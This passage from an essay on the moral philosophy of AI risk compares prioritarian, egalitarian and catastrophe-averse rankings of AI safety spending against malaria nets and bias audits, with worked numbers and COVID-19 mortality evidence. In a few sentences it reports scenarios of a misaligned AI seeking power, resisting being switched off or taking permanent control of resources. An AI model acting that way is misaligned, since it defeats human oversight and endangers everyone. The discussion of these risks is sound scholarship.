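The function f always rises with well-being, but more and more slowly, which mathematicians call being concave. Utilitarianism uses the same sum with f(u) = u. A common choice for prioritarians comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson's work on inequality:

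f(u) = u^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or the natural logarithm of u if γ = 1

The number γ (gamma) sets how much priority the worse off get. A small benefit to someone with lifetime well-being u has the weight u^(−γ), so if γ is zero, equal benefits count equally, whoever receives them. If Bob's lifetime well-being is a fifth of Ann's, a small benefit to Bob counts 5^γ times as much as the same benefit to Ann, which is five times as much if γ is 1, 25 times if γ is 2, and 125 times if γ is 3.

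Suppose that Ann has 100 units of lifetime well-being and Bob has 25. If γ is one half, f is the square root of u, apart from a constant that doesn't affect rankings. Ann contributes 10 to the sum and Bob contributes 5. Eleven more units would raise Bob's contribution by 1 but Ann's by only about 0.54.

### Levelling down and extinction

Bob's weight in this formula depends only on his own level, and would be the same if Ann did not exist. Outcome egalitarianism, by contrast, is the view that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. One simple egalitarian formula subtracts a penalty for inequality:

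V = average well-being − λ × average gap between two people

The number λ (lambda) says how much inequality matters. If λ is 0.2, Ann and Bob's situation scores 62.5 − 15 = 47.5.

If an accident reduces Ann to 25 and leaves Bob unchanged, the gap closes, so an egalitarian has to accept that the accident made things better in one respect. A prioritarian sees no improvement in any respect, because the sum has fallen from 15 to 10. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this problem for egalitarianism the levelling-down objection, and many people who find it convincing become prioritarians.

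Extinction looks like the extreme case of levelling down. If everyone died, no one would be left to be unequal, so egalitarians would apparently have to find something good in it. They can answer that well-being also matters, and that losing it would be far worse than the inequality. In the formula above, for example, the accident lowers the score from 47.5 to 25. The objection therefore shows only that egalitarians need some value besides equality to explain why extinction is bad.

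The objection is also weaker when well-being is measured over whole lives. If everyone died tomorrow, a five-year-old would have had five years of life and her grandmother eighty, and the child could never catch up. Extinction could therefore worsen lifetime inequality among people now alive, and it would prevent inequality only among people not yet born.

### One certain death or a risk that everyone shares

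The dispute about AI often sets fairly certain harm to a few people against a small chance of disaster for all. In a simple version of this choice, each of a hundred people can expect a lifetime well-being of 100, or only 25 if they die now. One option will certainly kill one named person, while the other has a 1% chance of killing all hundred and otherwise kills nobody. A utilitarian is indifferent between the options because each has one expected death.

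Prioritarians have to decide when to apply the extra weight. *Ex ante* prioritarians apply it before the outcome is known, to each person's expected well-being. The named victim has an expected well-being of 25 and the other 99 people have 100 each, so with square roots the first option scores 99 × 10 + 5 = 995. Under the shared risk, each person's expected well-being is 99% of 100 plus 1% of 25, which is 99.25. Its square root is about 9.96, so the hundred people together score about 996.2, and the shared risk is better on this view.

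*Ex post* prioritarians apply the weight to how people's lives turn out in each possible outcome, then average over the outcomes. The single death still scores 995. The shared risk has a 99% chance of scoring 1,000, if nobody dies, and a 1% chance of scoring 500, if everyone does, which also averages to 995. *Ex post* prioritarians are therefore indifferent between the two, whatever the value of γ.

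An *ex post* egalitarian prefers the shared risk. Expected average well-being is 99.25 under both options, but the single death leaves one person far worse off than the other 99. Under the shared risk, everyone has the same outcome, so there is no inequality to penalise.

Someone who is averse to catastrophe thinks a hundred deaths at once are more than a hundred times as bad as one. If the badness of an event grows with the square of the number of deaths, the single certain death counts as 1, and the shared 1% risk of a hundred deaths counts as 1% of 10,000, or 100. This person therefore prefers the single death.

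| View | One named person dies | 1% chance that all die | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ex ante* prioritarianism (γ = ½) | 995 | 996.2 | Shared risk |
| *Ex post* prioritarianism (γ = ½) | 995 | 995 | Indifferent |
| *Ex post* egalitarianism (λ = 0.2) | 98.95 | 99.25 | Shared risk |
| Catastrophe aversion (deaths squared) | −1 | −100 | Single death |

Preferring the shared risk implies that, if money could remove only one of the two dangers, it should save the named victim. Two of the four views therefore imply spending on the certain harm first, which gives critics of AI safety some support, though it is limited. In this example, an *ex ante* prioritarian would regard a shared risk of 1.33% as exactly as bad as the certain death, so the preference disappears if the chance of disaster rises by a third. If γ is 2 instead of one half, the shared risk has to reach about 3.9% to be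 as bad as the certain death. A funder who believes that one programme would prevent ten times as many expected deaths as another would not change course over a difference of this size.

The *ex ante* preference also depends on knowing who will die. If a lottery picks the victim, each of the hundred people faces a 1% risk on both options and can expect 99.25, so an *ex ante* prioritarian is indifferent too. The decision analysts Keeney and Winkler drew this distinction in 1985, in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, which separates fairness in the process that leads to deaths from fairness in the deaths themselves. Many AI harms fall between a named victim and a lottery. Nobody knows in advance which claimants the welfare software will wrongly flag, but in the hypothetical country the risk was one in ten for the migrant minority and one in 90 for everyone else. (Whether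 the person who is certain to lose also has a stronger *complaint* than anyone who bears a small risk is a separate question, because complaints need not add up as these scores do.)

### Keeney's conflict between equity and catastrophe avoidance

Governments might like to spread risks fairly and also to take special care to avoid disasters, but Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that the two aims conflict. He proved that anyone who ranks options by the number of deaths and prefers individual risks to be more equal must be "risk prone" about that number, meaning willing to gamble on it.

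An example with two people shows why. Suppose Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe, so there will be exactly one death. A fairer arrangement would give each of them an independent 50% risk. There would then be a 25% chance that neither dies, a 50% chance that one does, and a 25% chance that both do, so the expected number of deaths is still one. Anyone who prefers the fairer arrangement accepts a chance of two deaths in return for an equal chance of none. Someone who thinks two deaths are more than twice as bad as one has to reject the fairer arrangement, even though Ann is then certain to die.

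Expected deaths and average risk per person, the figures that officials commonly use, are the same for both arrangements, so they give no reason to choose one over the other. Keeney pointed out that neither measure promotes equity. His companion paper, *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, discusses projects such as power plants, where a small group may bear the risk while another gets the benefit. Similarly, data workers in Nairobi watch the disturbing material while users elsewhere get the filtered product.

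Sharing risks fairly can conflict with treating very large disasters as specially bad, so a critic who wants to do both will sometimes have to choose. A safety researcher who gives catastrophes extra weight because they are catastrophes has to accept that this can concentrate danger on a few people. Many safety researchers don't need the extra weight, since they think the expected number of deaths is large enough to justify their work.

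### Fleurbaey's way of judging outcomes

The economist Marc Fleurbaey thinks the usual *ex ante* and *ex post* methods are both wrong. His objection to *ex ante* egalitarians, who apply their concern for equality to people's expectations, also applies to *ex ante* prioritarians. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) imagines that climate change will benefit either the high latitudes or the low ones and badly hurt the other, and that nobody knows which. Suppose everyone now has 58, and afterwards half the world will have 100 and the other half 16. Each person still expects 58, so *ex ante* egalitarians and prioritarians would see no harm. Yet the world is certain to become very unequal, and they would condemn that outcome as soon as they knew who had lost.

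The usual *ex post* method fails in a different case. Suppose everyone could either have 49 for certain or share a gamble with an even chance that they all get 100 or all get 4. The gamble offers each person 52 on average, and everyone ends up equally well off either way. If each outcome is scored by its square root, the certain option scores 7 per person and the gamble only 6, so an *ex post* prioritarian would stop people from taking the gamble even though it is better for each of them in expectation.

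Fleurbaey instead starts by finding, for each possible outcome, the level of well-being that would be just as good as that outcome's unequal distribution if everyone had it. He then averages these levels, weighted by probability. He proves that any method that avoids both errors, and never treats a riskless change that benefits everyone as making things worse, must rank options in essentially this way.

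In the hundred-person case, the single death is as good as everyone having 99.0, while the shared risk scores 99.25. Fleurbaey therefore prefers the shared risk, even when nobody knows beforehand who the single victim will be. He finds it intuitive that a hazard that is certain to kill someone is less acceptable than one with a good chance of killing nobody, and the shared risk leaves a 99% chance of no deaths.

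In return, Fleurbaey accepts the drawback that how well off a person is matters relative to everyone else, including people the decision cannot affect. A choice about the future can therefore depend on how well people lived centuries ago. He tries to make this more acceptable by comparing it to sustainability, the idea that later generations should not be worse off than earlier ones.

Fleurbaey's method does not imply that people should care less about extinction. He thinks catastrophe avoidance seems attractive mainly because people worry that a disaster in one generation will threaten the next. He sets that worry aside by assuming a fixed population that already includes everyone who will ever live. With extinction, the worry is justified because later generations would never exist. The hundred-person case is therefore much less relevant to a disaster that ends humanity than to one that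 kills many people.

### What a billion dollars might buy

Real programmes rarely prevent equal numbers of expected deaths, so their costs can matter more than any of these preferences. The best-known estimate for AI comes from *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), which argues that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. The paper assumes at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse over the coming century, and estimates that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Together, these figures imply that spending $1 billion would cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000.

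The 0.001 (0.1%) figure is an assumption. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for estimates about AI safety work, and an earlier draft, also called *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, introduces the figure with the word "Suppose". They chose 0.1% to be very cautious relative to expert judgements, which tend to lie between 1% and 10%. The claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes has even less support.

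Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one in 100,000 would avert 80,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, at $12,500 each. If the assumption is right, this estimate is generous to AI safety, because it counts every existential catastrophe as killing everyone now alive. In some of the scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill describe, people survive under permanent domination, and a catastrophe late in the century would come after many of today's adults had died of other causes.

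Global health offers a comparison with much better evidence. GiveWell is a non-profit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities* gives an average cost per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for malaria nets, with the other two programmes on the list in between. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026 and expects the programmes to save about 86,000 lives, or just under $5,000 per life.

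Coefficient Giving has such a budget. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced in July 2026 that it would give GiveWell's programmes $1 billion that year. In 2021, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it was the only major foundation Greaves and MacAskill could name that had risks from superintelligent AI as a key focus. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. That may be optimistic, since according to the announcement, slightly more than $1 billion of earlier giving saved over 100,000 lives, although some of that money may have had other aims.

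If only people now alive count and the 0.001 figure is right, global health therefore saves 2.5 times as many lives as AI safety, even if the funder gives no priority to the worse off. If the people whom health programmes save have a fifth of other people's well-being, giving them priority with a γ of 1 increases global health's advantage from 2.5 times to 12.5 times.

A higher estimate of the danger reverses the ranking. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 leading AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5%. If $1 billion still prevented 1% of catastrophes, it would avert four million expected deaths among people now alive, at $250 per death averted. Safety spending would then have a twentyfold advantage, and γ would have to be about 1.9 to cancel it, which means counting a benefit to the worst off twenty times as much as the same benefit to other people.

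### Counting the future

Greaves and MacAskill do not stop at people now alive. Their "restricted estimate" assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years with ten billion lives per century, which makes 10¹⁴ future lives, or 100 trillion. Cutting the risk by one in 100,000 is then worth a billion lives, at $1 each. Their main estimate, which allows for space settlement and conscious machines, is ten billion times larger still. (Whether people who might never exist have any claim on the living is a further question.)

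If saving a future life costs $1 and saving a life through global health costs $5,000, the life saved through global health would have to count 5,000 times as much to be the better buy. If the worst off have a fifth of other people's well-being, 5^γ must equal 5,000, so γ must be about 5.3. At that value, one more good day for a poor person would outweigh more than thirteen good years for someone five times as well off. Few people who favour the poor would go that far. The required value depends on how badly off the poor are, and it falls to 3.7 if they have only a tenth of other people's well-being.

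The other inputs can change the answer even more. Every row of the table assumes that saving a life through global health costs $5,000 and that the worst off have a fifth of other people's well-being. The last column gives the value of γ above which global health is the better buy.

| Cut in risk from $1 billion (percentage points) | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | γ needed |
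|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8 billion | 80,000 | $12,500 | None |
| 0.05 | 8 billion | 4 million | $250 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 100 trillion | 1 billion | $1 | 5.3 |
| 0.00001 | 100 trillion | 10 million | $100 | 2.4 |
| 0.00000001 | 100 trillion | 10,000 | $100,000 | None |

Greaves and MacAskill give the last row's inputs as an example of what someone would have to believe to reject their conclusion. In that example, the chance of catastrophe and the share of it that $1 billion could remove are both 0.001%. They call this combination unreasonable but admit that the issue is contentious. The fourth row departs much less from their view. It uses their 0.1% chance of catastrophe, but has $1 billion preventing one in 10,000 such catastrophes instead of one in 100. A γ of 2.4 would then be enough to put global health first.

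Their figures for other dangers show how much their case depends on AI. On the restricted estimate, funding health systems that could stop an extinction-level pandemic saves 0.02 lives per $100, or one life per $5,000, which is no better than malaria nets. Looking for the remaining large asteroids costs more than $3 million per life saved. Of the three, asteroid detection has the firmest evidence and AI safety the weakest, yet only AI safety is estimated to save lives more cheaply than malaria nets, by a factor of thousands.

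The figures are also from 2021, when Open Philanthropy was spending less than $30 million a year on risks from AI. Two years later, Britain alone committed £100 million to its taskforce. More spending usually means the cheapest opportunities are gone, although the danger may have grown too. Greaves and MacAskill were unsure whether their view would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, so a good case for spending the next billion dollars does not by itself justify spending the next hundred billion.

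Critics may therefore do better to dispute the inputs than to look for a higher γ. Wilkinson reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in *How to neglect the long term*. He argues that moral theories that firmly rule out longtermism have severe theoretical drawbacks, and that appealing to facts is the more promising way to deny longtermism.

### Does the case survive *ex post* prioritarianism?

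Greaves and MacAskill claim that their argument holds for *ex post* prioritarians as well as utilitarians, but they defend this in a single sentence. They observe that someone who is risk averse about total well-being has even more reason to prevent catastrophes, and add that similar remarks apply to *ex post* prioritarianism "with only minor modifications".

The comparison between prioritarianism and risk aversion is weaker than it looks. An empty world has very low total wellbeing, so a risk-averse planner gives it extra weight. A prioritarian does not, because the extra weight goes to people whose lives go badly, and an empty world has no people. If future generations would be much better off than a child who dies of malaria today, giving priority to the worse off counts in the child's favour.

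The formula also has a problem with extinction when γ is above 1, because Atkinson's function then gives every life a negative number, however good the life is. This does not matter when the same people exist in both options, because only the difference between the sums affects the choice. But if an official used the formula to decide whether future people should exist, each happy life would lower the sum, and extinction would look like an improvement. To avoid this, a prioritarian has to choose a level of well-being at which a new life adds nothing, and count only well-being above it. The idea of giving priority to the worse off does not determine what that level should be.

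Suppose γ is 2, so f(u) is −1/u, and the neutral level is 20. A future person with a lifetime well-being of 100 then adds 1/20 − 1/100, or 0.04. A child who would have died with a lifetime well-being of 4 and instead reaches 64 adds 1/4 − 1/64, or about 0.23. Saving the child counts for nearly six times as much as adding the future person, so the 5,000-fold advantage of AI safety falls to about 850-fold. Greaves and MacAskill's conclusion still holds by a wide margin if the 0.001 figure is right. It would fail if the neutral level were above 100, because every future life in the example would then count as a loss.

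Their claim is strongest for disasters that leave people alive but badly off. If an AI system or a dictator with AI police took permanent control, there might be as many future people as before, with much worse lives. If they had 20 instead of 100, sparing each of them would again count for 0.04, and nobody would have to decide what creating a life is worth. The earlier draft makes this point against critics who assume that the worst off are all alive today. It argues that climate change, misaligned AI or a repressive world regime could leave future people even worse off. Priority for the worse off is then a reason to prevent such a future, though the numbers are just as uncertain as those for extinction.

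### Early deaths and poor countries

If we judge how well off people are by their whole lives, a child who dies at two is among the worst-off people in the world, even if her parents are comfortable. GiveWell reports that malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them children under five in sub-Saharan Africa. Suppose that γ is 1 and that each year of life adds one unit. Saving a two-year-old who then lives to 62 counts for ln(62/2), or about 3.4. Saving a 40-year-old who then lives to 80 counts for ln(80/40), or about 0.7. The child gains 1.5 times as many years as the adult, but her gain counts for about five times as much.

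People who die young are worse off over their lives than people who grow old. Global health programs mostly save young children, so a figure that counts all deaths equally understates their value. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill young children too. If a catastrophe killed only part of humanity, much would depend on who died.

Most victims of biased software do not die young, so the ministry's welfare audits compare poorly with malaria nets by this measure. Suppose, generously, that £10 million of audits would have prevented all 20,000 wrongful stoppages in the hypothetical country. At about £4,000 a life, spending the same money on nets would save some 2,500 children, or one child for every eight claimants. If a claimant would otherwise have had 40 good years, and losing the payments was as bad for her as losing one of them, her loss counts for ln(40/39), or about 0.025.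 Around 136 such losses would match one child's death. For the audits to be as good a use of the money, each wrongful stoppage would have to be as bad for the claimant as losing about fourteen good years. Some of the Dutch families may have lost that much, but a typical wrongful stoppage surely does far less harm.

The audit figures are invented, and there may be no real cost-effectiveness estimate for work against AI bias comparable to GiveWell's. Producing one would require knowing how many people a system harms, how badly, and how much of that harm a given sum would prevent. The number of people harmed is often unknown because, for example, British police forces do not log how they use facial recognition. Work against bias could still be a good use of money, since a cheap correction to a program that decides millions of cases might do a great deal of good, but nobody can assume that it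 does more than malaria nets.

Prioritarianism gives no weight to borders either. According to GiveWell's report, about 41 of every 1,000 children in low- and middle-income countries die before age five, compared with five in rich countries. A poor person in London may still be better off than most people who have ever lived. An official who applied the formula to the whole world might move the money from both control research and welfare audits to vaccines.

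Critics could reply that a ministry's first duty is to its own residents, and that a state that wrongly stopped someone's payments owes that person the money. Both are reasons of justice, but neither is a reason to give priority to the worse off. Giving priority to the worse off worldwide would also change which concerns come first within AI ethics. Other things being equal, a prioritarian would raise the pay of data workers in Nairobi before making American hiring software fairer, even though the hiring software is the subject of a famous lawsuit.

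## Who would suffer most in a global catastrophe

People who prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe can agree with their critics that the worse off deserve priority. They argue that disasters usually hurt poor people most, so giving priority to the worse off is a reason to prevent such a catastrophe. If they are right, the critics are wrong to say that an AI catastrophe threatens everyone alike.

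The reply may hold for some catastrophes but not others. Catastrophes range from those in which most people survive and states keep working, as they did during COVID-19, to human extinction. Between these is collapse, in which trade, power supplies and governments fail for years, and hunger may kill more people than the original event.

### The evidence from COVID-19

In the United States, COVID-19 killed people with little education at a much higher rate than college graduates. Feldman and Bassett (2021), in *Variation in COVID-19 Mortality in the US by Race and Ethnicity*, combined death certificates with census data for 219 million adults aged 25 and over. After adjusting for age, they found that the disease killed 208 of every 100,000 people with no more than a high-school education in 2020, compared with 89 for college graduates. The rate was 265 for Latino people, 238 for Black people,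 116 for white people and 111 for Asian people. If everyone had died of COVID-19 at the same rate as white college graduates of their own age and sex, there would have been 48% fewer deaths overall and 71% fewer among ethnic minorities.

Education alone does not explain the ethnic gap, since Black men with a degree died about as often as white men who had not gone beyond high school. Feldman and Bassett think much of the gap may come from exposure to the virus through crowded homes and high-risk jobs. *Occupation and Educational Attainment Characteristics Associated With COVID-19 Mortality* (Matthay, Duchowny and colleagues, 2022) covers 25 million working-age Californians. It estimates that 43% fewer would have died if everyone had faced the same risk as people with the safest combination of education and job.

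The pattern between countries is less consistent. Estimates of deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic suggest that rich countries did best, but the very poorest may not have done worst. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) puts excess deaths, meaning those that would not have occurred without the pandemic, at 14.83 million worldwide for 2020 and 2021. Over half were in lower-middle-income countries, which have roughly two-fifths of the world's people. But deaths rose by only 8% in the World Health Organization's African region, compared with 17% in Europe and 22% in the Americas. The African figure is very uncertain, because only six of the region's 47 countries had monthly data on deaths. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pools results from 79 countries, gives 76 excess deaths per 100,000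 people in high-income countries, 133 in lower-middle-income countries and 150 in upper-middle-income countries.

*Assessing the Burden of COVID-19 in Developing Countries* (Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues, 2021) compared antibody surveys with death records in 25 developing countries. An infected person there was about twice as likely to die as someone of the same age in a rich country. But the share of all infected people who died was similar, at about 0.5%, because poorer countries have younger populations.

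A made-up example shows how both can be true. In a rich country, a quarter of the people are over 60, and the virus kills 2% of the older people it infects and 0.04% of the younger ones. If it infects both age groups equally, it kills 0.53% of those infected. In a poor country, both risks are twice as high but only 12% of people are over 60, so it kills 0.55%. Comparing only these totals would miss that an infected person of any given age is twice as likely to die in the poor country.

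### Hospitals, savings, food and borders

Medical care is one reason for the difference. By December 2020, children in low- and middle-income countries had died of COVID-19 at about twice the rate of children in rich countries, according to *The differential impact of pediatric COVID-19*. Yet hospitals in rich countries admitted nearly 13 times as many children per million to intensive care. Malawi had only 25 critical-care beds for 19 million people, according to *A Framework for Improving Policy Priorities in Managing COVID-19 Challenges*.

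Savings affect who catches a disease. A street trader who lives on each day's earnings cannot stay at home for a month. *Global COVID-19 Policy Engagement With Scientific Research Information* adds that governments of developing countries lack the money to support people through long periods of distancing, and that several generations often share a home, so younger workers can infect their grandparents.

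In a nuclear war, soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the Earth for about a decade. Climate, crop and fishery models suggest that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, compared with about 360 million killed by the explosions.

The cold after a nuclear war would harm rich countries as well as poor ones. In a mid-sized scenario for a war between India and Pakistan, food production falls by less than 10% in those two countries, not counting damage from the bombs themselves, and by between 30% and 86% in the nuclear powers farther north, which include the United States, Russia and Britain. Australia does comparatively well because its wheat tolerates the cooling.

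These results assume that countries stop exporting food. A country that buys most of its grain abroad could then starve even if its own harvest was good. In the worst scenario for a war between India and Pakistan, about 2.5 billion people would have no food by the end of the second year. But the same models suggest there would be enough for everyone if countries shared food equally, households wasted none, and people ate the crops now fed to animals. Who starves therefore depends on who controls the food as well as on where crops fail.

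Within a country, who suffered most would depend heavily on prices. If food prices tripled, a family that had spent a tenth of its income on food would need three-tenths to buy the same amount, while a family that had spent half would need one and a half times its whole income. The richer family might also have relatives abroad or a second passport, and could leave before the shops emptied. A landless labourer might have to walk to a border that the neighbouring country had closed.

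### How far the pattern carries over to AI

Of the possible AI catastrophes, a pandemic engineered with AI's help would most resemble COVID-19. Poor people would again have less medical care and less room to isolate, and would probably wait longer for a vaccine. Poor countries might also lose the protection that their younger populations gave them against COVID-19. If the virus were equally dangerous at every age, a country with twice the usual risk of death at each age would lose twice the usual share of the people infected, because a younger population would not offset the higher risk. If the virus were so lethal that doctors could save hardly anyone, better hospitals would make little difference, and being able to avoid other people would matter more.

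An attack on infrastructure might at first hurt rich countries more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists information technology, finance and national security as especially vulnerable sectors. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 51.5% of people had access to electricity in 2022, according to Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries*. A power cut would not directly affect people without electricity, but they would still suffer if the attack stopped fuel deliveries, closed ports or cut off the phone networks through which relatives send money. Their governments would also have less to spend on repairs than those of rich countries.

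Experts' definitions of catastrophe can hide such losses. The survey's examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Malawi produces far less than $100 billion a year, so it could lose a whole year's output without reaching the financial threshold, while a bad month on the world's stock markets could easily pass it.

Loss of control is the hardest case to judge, because no past disaster was much like it. If an AI system disrupted trade for some months before people regained control, poor countries would probably suffer most, for the same reasons as in other crises. If it took control of the world's resources permanently, savings and a second passport might only delay the harm to a family for a short time.

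### The Global South's stake in highly capable AI

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) apply a version of the reply to the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They expect rich countries to build these systems and the Global South to suffer disproportionately from them, through economic decline, deadlier wars, lasting dictatorship, manipulation, the subordination of local cultures, and mass death.

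For most of these dangers, Abungu and colleagues identify an existing weakness that would make it worse. For example, many poor countries have grown by selling cheap labour. If AI can do the work of an overseas call centre, a client may bring that work home. War is already more common in parts of the Global South, and armed groups can use advanced weapons that they didn't build. Abungu and colleagues cite accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates supplied drones and other weapons to the warring factions in Sudan. Foreign backers could supply AI weapons in the same way.

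The claim about manipulation has less support. Abungu and colleagues cite lower levels of education in developing countries and surveys in which people there expressed more trust in AI. Neither shows how easily an AI system could mislead someone. In their section on mass death, they describe how a misaligned system might seek power and resist being switched off, but they give no reason to expect it to kill a larger share of people in the Global South than elsewhere. The argument from vulnerability is therefore strongest for war and economic decline, and weakest for loss of control, which worries many AI safety researchers most.

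Poor countries may also have more influence over the danger than outsiders assume. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) point out in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that countries such as India and Brazil could host data centres that train advanced models. Companies may also depend on workers in the Global South for the human feedback that shapes a model's behaviour. Governments could impose safety conditions on either activity. Poor countries have also influenced treaties on climate change and intellectual property, so they might help to shape one on AI. But some may decide that they need highly capable AI for their development and resist limits on it.

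More recent work on Africa supports the general claim about vulnerability. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) argues that AI risks are no less urgent in Africa, even though fewer people there use the technology, and may be more severe because communities have fewer resources. It separates immediate risks from "remote" ones that could be catastrophic, but treats both as matters for African policy. Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) likewise describes Africa as more exposed to harm and as having little influence over how the world governs AI. These are judgements about vulnerability, not estimates of how many Africans a catastrophe would kill.

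### Absolute loss, relative loss and extinction

Whether the poor suffer "most" also depends on how one measures suffering. Suppose a collapse reduces a rich person's lifetime well-being from 100 to 15 and a poor person's from 25 to 10. The poor person ends up worse off, but the rich person loses more, both in absolute terms (85 units against 15) and as a share of what they had (85% against 60%). Even a prioritarian who set γ at 1 would count the rich person's loss as greater. The reply therefore needs evidence about how much a collapse would take from poor people, such as the higher death rates that COVID-19 caused among people with little education, and not just evidence that they would end up in the worst position.

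Extinction would kill everyone, however rich. People in poor countries could still lose more years of life, because they are younger on average. Suppose a typical person in a poor country is 19 and could expect to live to 68, while a typical person in a rich country is 44 and could expect to live to 83. The poor person would lose 49 years and the rich person 39. But the rich person would lose more well-being if their remaining years would have been more than about a quarter better than the poor person's. Prioritarians would also have a reason to give more weight to the poor person's loss, because that person has had only 19 years of life.

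These differences are much smaller than the gaps in medical care or savings. If a pandemic that most people survive and an extinction event would kill the same number of poor people, someone who wanted to help the poor in particular would have more reason to prevent the pandemic, because the poor would make up a larger share of the dead. Safety researchers who care mainly about extinction therefore need further argument before they can rely on the evidence from COVID-19.

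The evidence also suggests spending the money differently. If poor people die in disasters because they lack hospitals and food reserves, providing these would save many of them, whatever caused the disaster, and would also help in years without one. A critic could accept that catastrophe hits the poor hardest and still prefer funding a clinic in Malawi to funding research on controlling AI. But the clinic would not help against extinction, so the choice again depends on which catastrophe the funder fears.

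### Who profits from taking the risk

Two people can face the same danger and have very different reasons to accept it. Suppose that building a powerful AI system carries a 2% chance of killing everyone, and that a shareholder and a farmer each have 50 good years left. Each loses one good year in expectation from the danger. If the project succeeds, the shareholder gains the equivalent of ten good years and the farmer gains half a year. Overall, the shareholder has an expected gain of 8.8 years, while the farmer has an expected loss of about half a year.

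The farmer has grounds to object to this arrangement even though extinction would also kill the shareholder. Abungu and colleagues similarly call mass death in the Global South "particularly unjust" if it comes from technology that mainly benefits the Global North. This argument may answer the critics better than the claim that the poor would suffer more, because it also applies to extinction.

Some of the people who would profit from AI admit the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. It also reports that Elon Musk takes part in the race to build superintelligence because he believes it would happen without him. That belief may explain why a company does not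 stop, but it does not help a farmer who has no part in the race.

The gains could be fairer than in this example. If AI produced a cheap malaria vaccine, the farmer might gain more than the shareholder, and delaying the system to make it safer would harm the poor as well. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) argues, however, that increasingly capable AI may widen the gap between countries that are already powerful and populations that have little presence in the data and weak ties to the formal economy. These populations might become somewhat richer and still fall further behind. How the gains are distributed will depend partly on who owns the systems and what they charge.

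### Torres's rejoinder

Torres points out that marginalized groups also lose if the money goes to preventing a hypothetical disaster. This still applies even if a real disaster would hit them hardest. Well-off people lose much less from a false alarm, because the money would not have been spent on them anyway.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) adds that the precautions themselves can hurt poor countries. It argues that institutions in the Global North define safety largely in terms of existential risk and so overlook over-policing, biometric exclusion and the suppression of dissent in the Global South. Rules that take effect above a certain amount of computing power can also keep local developers out and leave their countries dependent on foreign companies. How much harm these rules do depends on how governments write them, and a threshold high enough to cover only the largest developers might avoid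 most of it.

Torres is right that a false alarm would harm marginalized people more than others. But so would a missed warning, in a disaster that most people survived. The ministry therefore can't decide which mistake to risk by considering their interests alone. The choice depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

Suppose, as before, that £10 million of audits would prevent 20,000 wrongful stoppages of benefits, and that 100 stoppages are as bad as one death. The audits are then worth 200 lives. The money could instead be spent on stopping AI systems from helping anyone to make a pandemic virus. Suppose the pandemic would kill 2% of the population but 4% of the country's one million claimants, or 40,000 people. For claimants to gain as much as they would from the audits, the £10 million would have to cut the chance of the pandemic by half a percentage point,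 which is a lot to expect from that sum.

If officials also count poor people abroad, a much smaller cut in risk would be enough. A billion people facing the same 4% risk would suffer 40 million deaths, so the cut would need to be only 0.0005 percentage points. If the poor died at the same 2% rate as everyone else, the cut would have to be twice as large, whether or not officials count people abroad. The unequal death rate therefore changes the result by a factor of two, while counting poor people abroad changes it by a factor of a thousand.

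Catastrophes that most people survive hurt the poor more than the rich, and critics are wrong to assume that they affect both equally. Anyone who cares about the worse off therefore has a reason to help prevent such disasters. How much to spend on prevention depends far more on how likely the catastrophe is, and on how much of the danger the money would remove, than on who would suffer most.

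## Certain harm to some and uncertain harm to everyone

Many critics dismiss an AI catastrophe as "speculative", which can mean that it is improbable, that nobody can give it a reliable probability, or that nothing like it has ever happened. They usually want the catastrophe to count for less than a harm that has already happened, such as a wrongful arrest, but not every meaning of the word justifies giving it less weight.

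### Three meanings of "speculative"

An improbable harm should count for less than a certain one, and if the probability is small enough, even a terrible harm may be a low priority. But the same discount applies to work on present harms, so an audit with a one-in-three chance of preventing a wrongful arrest is worth a third as much as one certain to prevent it. A probability of several per cent is also not small, since no regulator would license a dam with a 5% chance of bursting.

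An unreliable probability estimate can be too low as well as too high. Suppose the ministry trusts three advisers equally, and they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 5% and 30%. The average is about 12%. An official who assumed zero because the advisers disagreed would be using a figure lower than any of their estimates.

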